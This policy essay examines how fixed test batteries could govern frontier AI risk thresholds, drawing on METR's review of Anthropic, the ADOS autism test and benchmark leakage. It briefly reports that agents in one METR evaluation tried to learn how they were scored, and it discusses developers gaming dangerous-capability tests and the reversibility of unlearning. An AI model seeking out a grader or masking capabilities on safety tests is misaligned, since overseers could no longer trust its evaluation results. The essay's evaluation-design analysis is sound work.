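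METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR also made its own estimate. From August to October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

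The answer depends heavily on the indicator. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's main analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, before METR included the newest internal models. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

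The staff may well be right about their own speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to work roughly ten times faster to double overall progress, because experiments and training runs also need computing power, which AI assistance doesn't supply. A developer that could choose its indicator after seeing the results could report a factor well below 2 or far above it. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

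In an amended prospectus for its planned share offering, filed on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before, Anthropic said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card covers one model, while the prospectus covers the company's research as a whole.

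A mechanical rule might have been less cautious. If Anthropic had been required to act only when a central estimate of observed progress reached 2.0, neither 1.97 nor 1.9 would have been enough. But if METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is a 95% interval, there was roughly a one-in-three chance that the true factor was above 2. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a 1% chance would justify acting. A better mechanical rule would therefore use the chance that the true factor is above the threshold, not the central estimate.

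Acting on expectations also makes sense when measurements arrive late. A benchmark trend shows faster progress only after researchers have built the models behind it. In an earlier filing, on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions included forecasts for future models. The prospectus also didn't say which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

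It is also hard to know how much the cautious verdict hurt Anthropic. A company can face lawsuits if it leaves a known risk out of a prospectus, and some investors may be pleased to hear that its research is speeding up. The announcement did not trigger a pause. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", and its policy sets out plans for this stage, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems. These measures could be valuable, but they are much less burdensome than the pause in the original policy.

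### Whether companies act on outside findings

Developers can also disregard tests run by others. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse results that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

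For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. To count, a response had to be something like a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A developer may fix a problem quietly, or release a new model that no longer has it, and neither would count. The researchers also had to judge what was proportionate. Still, outsiders can't distinguish a quiet fix from no fix, so a developer that did act has little evidence that it did. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal mechanisms for response and follow-up, based on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. A battery could include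 a simple version that requires the developer to respond publicly to each adverse result within a set time, even if only to say that it will do nothing.

### Rules for overriding a score

If people may override a battery's result, the developer should fix the thresholds before it tests the model. Otherwise it can avoid the need for an override by changing a threshold. Anthropic revised one of its weapons thresholds in its May 2026 policy update. The revision may have been a sensible correction, but such a change should apply only to models that the company hasn't started testing. A developer could reasonably tighten a threshold at any time.

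When a threshold relies on a forecast, the developer should also record which metric it is forecasting, the value it expects and the date, and give the record to an outside body if it can't publish it. After a year or two, that body could report how accurate the forecasts were. Without this rule, a developer could forecast whatever suited it and never have to account for being wrong.

Written reasons help only if they are specific enough to check. "The evaluators considered the result unrepresentative" could justify almost any override. A useful explanation would include the fact the battery missed, how someone else could confirm it, and what evidence would show that the override was a mistake. The developer should also have to treat similar cases alike. If it discards a high score because some test questions had leaked, it should check the low-scoring tests for equally serious faults.

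Outside review works better when the reviewers control their own conclusions. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of their review and redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto may influence reviewers who hope to be hired again, even if the company never uses it. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose when a redaction affected them. This is a clear improvement, although readers must still take much of METR's judgement on trust. One remedy would be to let a government institute see the full evidence and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

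Someone other than the developer should also be able to start a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust may request an external review of a Risk Report but had not done so for the August one. A rule that sends every override to review would be stronger, because it would not depend on someone choosing to request one.

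The most promising rule may be to let the people in charge add safeguards that the score doesn't require but not remove any that it does. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 releases, 100 are dangerous. The battery flags 90 of the dangerous models and 180 of the 900 safe ones. Reviewers then check every result, correcting half of the battery's errors and wrongly changing 10% of its correct results.

| Type of override | Dangerous models with strict safeguards | Safe models with strict safeguards |
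|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 180 |
| May only add safeguards | 95 | 252 |
| May only remove safeguards | 81 | 90 |
| Both | 86 | 162 |

If the reviewers may only add safeguards, they catch five additional dangerous models and cause 72 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. If they may only remove safeguards, they prevent 90 false alarms but miss nine additional dangerous models, which is worthwhile only if a miss is less than ten times as bad. So when misses are much worse than false alarms, reviewers with the same skill do good by adding safeguards and harm by removing them. In the example, giving them both powers leaves more dangerous models without strict safeguards than giving them neither.

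Under a strict one-way rule, a faulty battery could leave a harmless model under heavy restrictions for months. Anthropic's DNA test could pass designs that would not work, and so give such a model a high score. Developers need some way to remove a mistaken flag, but they could do it by producing better evidence instead of overruling the score. For example, an outside biologist could confirm the fault, and the developer could then run a replacement test or an uplift trial that it had specified in advance. The safeguards would stay in place until the new result arrived.

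A company that can't remove safeguards after a high score also has more reason to argue for a lenient cut-off or to put little effort into elicitation. A one-way rule would therefore work best if an outside body set the cut-off and could repeat some of the tests.

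## Keeping a fixed battery valid

Even if an outside body sets every cut-off carefully, the battery could no longer measure much two years later. The ADOS has gone far longer than that between revisions, partly because of how its developers revised it and partly because children as a group change much more slowly than AI models.

### Revising the ADOS

The 1989 version had eight tasks and depended heavily on speech. In 1995 its developers published a separate test for young children who spoke little. It had twelve tasks, and only free play came from the original. The new test distinguished autism from other developmental delays in children aged two to five, but it was less accurate for those who had some speech, so neither test suited them well. The modular version of 2000 covered these children and added tasks for adolescents and adults.

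In 2007 Gotham and colleagues changed the scoring without changing the tasks. They reanalysed 1,630 assessments from Modules 1 to 3 and chose the items that best separated the diagnostic groups. The 2000 algorithm had separate cut-offs for communication and social interaction. The new one combined these into a single group and also counted repetitive behaviour, which the old cut-offs did not include.

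The second edition, published in 2012, adopted these algorithms and added the Toddler Module because Module 1 had worked poorly with the youngest children. It kept the 2000 algorithm for Module 4, which Hus and Lord replaced in 2014. The 1989 version was current for 11 years and the 2000 version for 12, although an alternative to the 2000 version's scoring for children was published after seven. The 2012 edition is still in use after 14 years.

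Such long intervals were possible because four-year-olds in 2012 were presumably no better at the tasks than four-year-olds in 2000, and hardly any had practised them. The developers also kept most of the item codes, so researchers could work out new totals from old records. Evaluators of AI models could do the same if they kept full logs of every run, but they can't expect the tasks to be as hard for next year's models as for this year's.

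### How long one result holds

*The stability of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule‐2 in children* (Schaubroeck, Demurie and colleagues, 2025) examines how long a single result lasts when the child is changing quickly. The researchers followed 304 children in four European countries, each with an older autistic sibling. Examiners gave the children the ADOS-2 at up to three ages, and the researchers recorded whether each child reached the autism spectrum cut-off.

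| Interval | Above the cut-off, and still above later | Below the cut-off, but above later | Same result both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 24 months | 21 of 35 | 24 of 62 | 61% |
| 24 to 36 months | 81 of 120 | 48 of 176 | 71% |
| 14 to 36 months | 24 of 34 | 28 of 61 | 60% |

Even the 71% agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because about 51% of the children would have had the same result twice by chance. Of the 95 children with results at all three ages, 51 changed category at least once. Clinicians diagnosed autism in 26 of the 95 at 36 months. Of the 69 children they did not diagnose, 42 had scored above the cut-off at some point.

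Some of these changes were probably real, and others were measurement error near the cut-off. Moving a child to a harder module may also have raised some scores. Clinicians' diagnoses are more stable than results from the test alone. Schaubroeck and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 82 to 93% of autism diagnoses made at 18 or 24 months still held at age three.

Results also differed between the four countries, even though examiners had trained and met to keep their scoring consistent. At 36 months, 42% of the non-autistic children in Sweden scored above the cut-off, compared with 15% in the UK. The researchers couldn't tell whether differences in the samples, the scoring or the diagnoses caused this.

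### When to retest a model

A model's weights stay the same until the developer changes them, so a result for an unchanged model doesn't expire the way a toddler's does as the child develops. The result can still become misleading if the model gets better tools, new agent software or a larger token budget, so evaluators should record the model version and set-up with each result. Users may also discover better ways to elicit the model's capabilities, which is a reason to retest after a fixed period even if nothing else has changed.

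Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The European Union's code of practice calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points, which the developer can define by measures such as time, training compute or user access. It also calls for an updated report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

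Running the full battery after every minor update would be wasteful when it includes human trials. Evaluators could first give the updated model 50 automated tasks that the old version has already attempted, and look at the tasks where the results differ. Suppose the new version solves nine that the old one failed, and fails one that the old one solved. If the update had not changed the model's ability on these tasks, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time, so the model should take the full battery.

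Each new version should be compared with the last version that took the full battery, not with the version just before it. Otherwise a developer could release five updates that each added four percentage points, too little for the short test to detect, and end up with a model 20 points stronger that nobody had fully tested.

### Why a list of tasks ages

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, shows how quickly models' scores on a test can rise. In the paper that introduced it in January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The two scores aren't fully comparable because the later model had tools, but the test went from nearly impossible to mostly solved in 22 months. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale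 AI, have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 68% on that version by October, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

Rising ability is the least harmful reason for a test to become outdated, because the scores are still correct even after a ceiling effect sets in. Leakage, however, makes the scores wrong. Someone posts a task online, a developer's software collects the page as training data, and the next model can reproduce the answer. A model that can solve 40% of a battery without leaked answers, and has memorised the answers to a fifth of it, will score about 52%, which would put it over a cut-off of 50%.

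Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing over 1,000 new problems to match a well-known public set. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, though the frontier models of the time showed little sign of a drop. So leakage seems to be a real but not always large problem.

Developers can also optimise for a test they know. They want a high score on most benchmarks, but a low score on a dangerous-capability test lets them avoid delays and safeguards. A developer could lower the score by removing all detailed virology from a model's training data, which might well make the model safer. But it could lower the score just as much by removing only material close to the test questions, which would hardly reduce the danger.

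In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied models from which researchers had tried to erase dangerous knowledge. With one leading method, further training on just ten unrelated examples brought most of the knowledge back. A low score on a fixed battery may therefore not show that a model has lost the knowledge being tested.

Leakage and optimisation push a score in opposite directions, but evaluators can't assume they cancel out. Models may also search for the marking scheme. METR found in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation had tried to learn how it was scored.

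Finally, the danger a score represents can change while the model and the test stay the same. If gene-synthesis companies screened orders much more strictly, a model that could design a dangerous sequence would be less useful to an attacker. Someone would then have to review the cut-off, even if every task still worked.

### Secret banks and parallel forms

The usual defence against leakage is an item bank, a large secret stock of tasks from which evaluators draw some for each test. Evaluators can use up a bank quickly. If it holds 1,000 tasks and each test uses a random 250, roughly the number needed to judge a model close to the cut-off, they will have used about 76% of the bank after five tests and 94% after ten.

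Testing a model normally sends every task to its developer, because the model runs on the developer's computers. The developer could promise not to keep the tasks, but outsiders would find this hard to verify. An institute could instead run the model on its own machines if the developer agreed to hand over the weights. Otherwise, the safest course is to retire each task after one use. If a good task takes ten hours to write and check, replacing 250 of them takes 2,500 hours, and tasks that require a human baseline take far longer.

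Draws also differ in difficulty. If a model would solve half of all the tasks in the bank, its scores on two random sets of 50 will typically differ by about ten percentage points. Exam boards reduce this problem with parallel forms, which are versions of a test matched for content and difficulty. Matching requires results from earlier models, so evaluators have to show the tasks to some models before using them on the next.

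### Anchors between versions

When the tasks change, the old cut-off may no longer mean the same thing. Designers can link two versions by including some shared tasks, called anchors. Suppose that, on the scale described earlier for difficulty matching, the old tasks all have a difficulty of 0, so the 50% cut-off corresponds to an ability of 0. Suppose also that the anchors show the new tasks are one unit harder. A model with an ability of 0 would solve only 27% of the new tasks, so the cut-off should move to 27%. A developer that left it at 50% would let much stronger models pass.

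Anchors have to stay in use, so they are more likely to leak than other tasks. If newer models have memorised some of them, the anchors will look easier and the other tasks harder by comparison. In the example, evaluators might conclude that the new tasks are two units harder and move the cut-off to 12%, which would flag many harmless models. They can guard against this by using many anchors and dropping any whose difficulty has shifted relative to the rest.

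AI evaluators have an advantage over the developers of the ADOS because they can give both versions of a battery to an old model, which hasn't aged. A child who was four in 2000 couldn't take the 2012 version at the same age. Running ten old models on both versions would directly check the anchors, but AI developers would need to keep those models available after withdrawing them from sale. Most old models are also too weak to show how the two versions compare at the top of the scale, where the cut-off may be.

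The judges need linking as well, because Sunkavalli found that severity shifted between versions. If evaluators changed the judge and the tasks at once, they couldn't tell which change had affected the scores. They should calibrate the new judge on old answers before introducing the new tasks, along with a new set of reference answers from experts.

### The cost of secrecy

According to the trade association techUK (2024), AISI keeps its detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation. This is sensible, but outsiders can't find mistakes in a test they can't see. When the research group FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, it estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The test's makers found a lower rate in their own check. FutureHouse could check the answers only because most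 of the questions were public. In a secret biology battery, errors on that scale might affect decisions for years.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that powerful systems need to be verified consistently against benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". Taylor founded the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company. The argument works well for procedures, scoring rules and software, but less well for the tasks themselves, because a public set would soon leak into training data and a detailed public test of pathogen design might help an attacker.

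For most subjects, publishing each form after it is retired would be a reasonable compromise. Outsiders could check the answers a year late, and the owner would have to say whether any correction changed a past verdict. For biology, a small group of cleared experts who had no part in writing the tasks could check the answers instead. Readers would have to trust that group, but that is better than trusting only the people who wrote the test.

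### Revision brings discretion back

Whoever revises the battery makes many of the choices that a fixed battery was supposed to remove. Suppose the owner has 300 candidate tasks and could defend either of two selections of 50. The newest model would score 46% on one and 54% on the other. With a cut-off of 50%, the owner's choice of selection decides the result, even though every task in both may be good.

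An owner could also retire a test just before an important release, or keep one that is no longer useful because its results are convenient. A published schedule for replacing tests would help, but new versions would have to come much more often than those of the ADOS. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen by an average of about three points a month. At that pace, the best score on a new test would rise from 20% to 80% in 20 months, so designers would need to start on the next version almost as soon as they issued the current one. A rule could also require a new version ahead of schedule, for example when any model scores above 70%.

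The owner should finish each form before evaluators see any results from the models that form will test. For one cycle, evaluators should run the old and new forms side by side and publish both scores. If the verdicts differ, the owner would have to explain why, and the stricter verdict could apply in the meantime. The people who choose the tasks shouldn't also set the cut-off, because someone who controls both can offset a change in one with a change in the other.

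Revising the battery still requires judgement, but people exercise it once per version, in front of outsiders, instead of once per model inside a company.

### Who could own it

A commercial publisher, Western Psychological Services, has sold the ADOS since 2001. Private ownership has done little to prevent criticism, because any qualified clinic can buy the test and any researcher can check the cut-offs against their own patients. Outsiders could not check a largely secret battery for AI models in this way, so its ownership would matter much more.

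Developers could most easily keep a battery up to date, because they see new models first and already employ people who build tests. But they would be writing the test for their own models, and a rival developer might reasonably refuse to have its models tested on it.

Independent evaluators such as METR have less to gain from a lenient result, but somebody still has to pay them. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes them as auditing systems on behalf of the companies that make them. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that one METR investigation cost $400,000 in tokens and ran on credits that OpenAI paid for. An owner of the battery would need steadier funding, though this example doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI. California's legislature has passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers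 by 2028. Certification might help with competence and conflicts of interest, but it wouldn't by itself give the verifiers a common test.

Government institutes can protect secrets and, as AISI points out, draw on national security expertise that others lack, but their access to models is weak. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. An institute in that position may hesitate to fail a model if the developer could refuse to supply the next one. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists the lack of statutory access among the gaps in British policy. The United States has a similar problem. A June 2026 order created a 30-day government review of frontier models, but the review is voluntary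 and gives the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

Standards bodies have experience getting competitors to agree on a method, but they are slow. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to produce a standard, which is longer than it took for AI models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam to rise from 8% to 74.2%. Standards bodies also publish their standards, so they couldn't easily keep test tasks secret.

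Dividing the work would probably be best. A standards body could maintain the parts that change slowly, such as the rules for anchors, scoring and revision. A government institute could hold the tasks and decide when to retire them, and certified evaluators could run the tests. Developers would supply access and report faulty tasks, but would have no vote on the tasks or the cut-offs.

Several institutes could also share the work of maintaining parallel forms. An international network on AI measurement has ten members, including the UK, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It completed its first guidance on best practice in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If five members each kept one form, a leak from one member would compromise only a fifth of the forms. However, the members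 would have to trust one another's work, and a government might be tempted to be lenient with its own country's companies.

### What official rules require in late 2026

None of the main official rules prescribes common tasks or cut-offs.

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to a fixed battery. Companies that sign it agree to assess the same four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. They must also use rigorous evaluation methods, but each company chooses its own tests and sets its own boundaries between risk tiers.

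California's SB 53 is binding, but it regulates disclosure more than measurement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies can verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company that replaced a hard test with an easy one might have to reveal the change, but these laws would not supply a standard test to compare the easy one with.

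The voluntary White House accord sets dates but leaves the content to the six companies. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company must announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The six could meet the January deadline with six different standards. The accord sets no deadline for the external auditors to finish their work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," which is a little unfair now that outside auditors are due.

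The British AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is working with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but is not seeking to mandate requirements. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* argues that voluntary commitments are only a start and that safety will require enforceable standards. A government could try a common battery by first requiring companies to run it and publish the scores, without attaching consequences to them. Evaluators would then have a few years of comparable results before anyone had to defend a cut-off.
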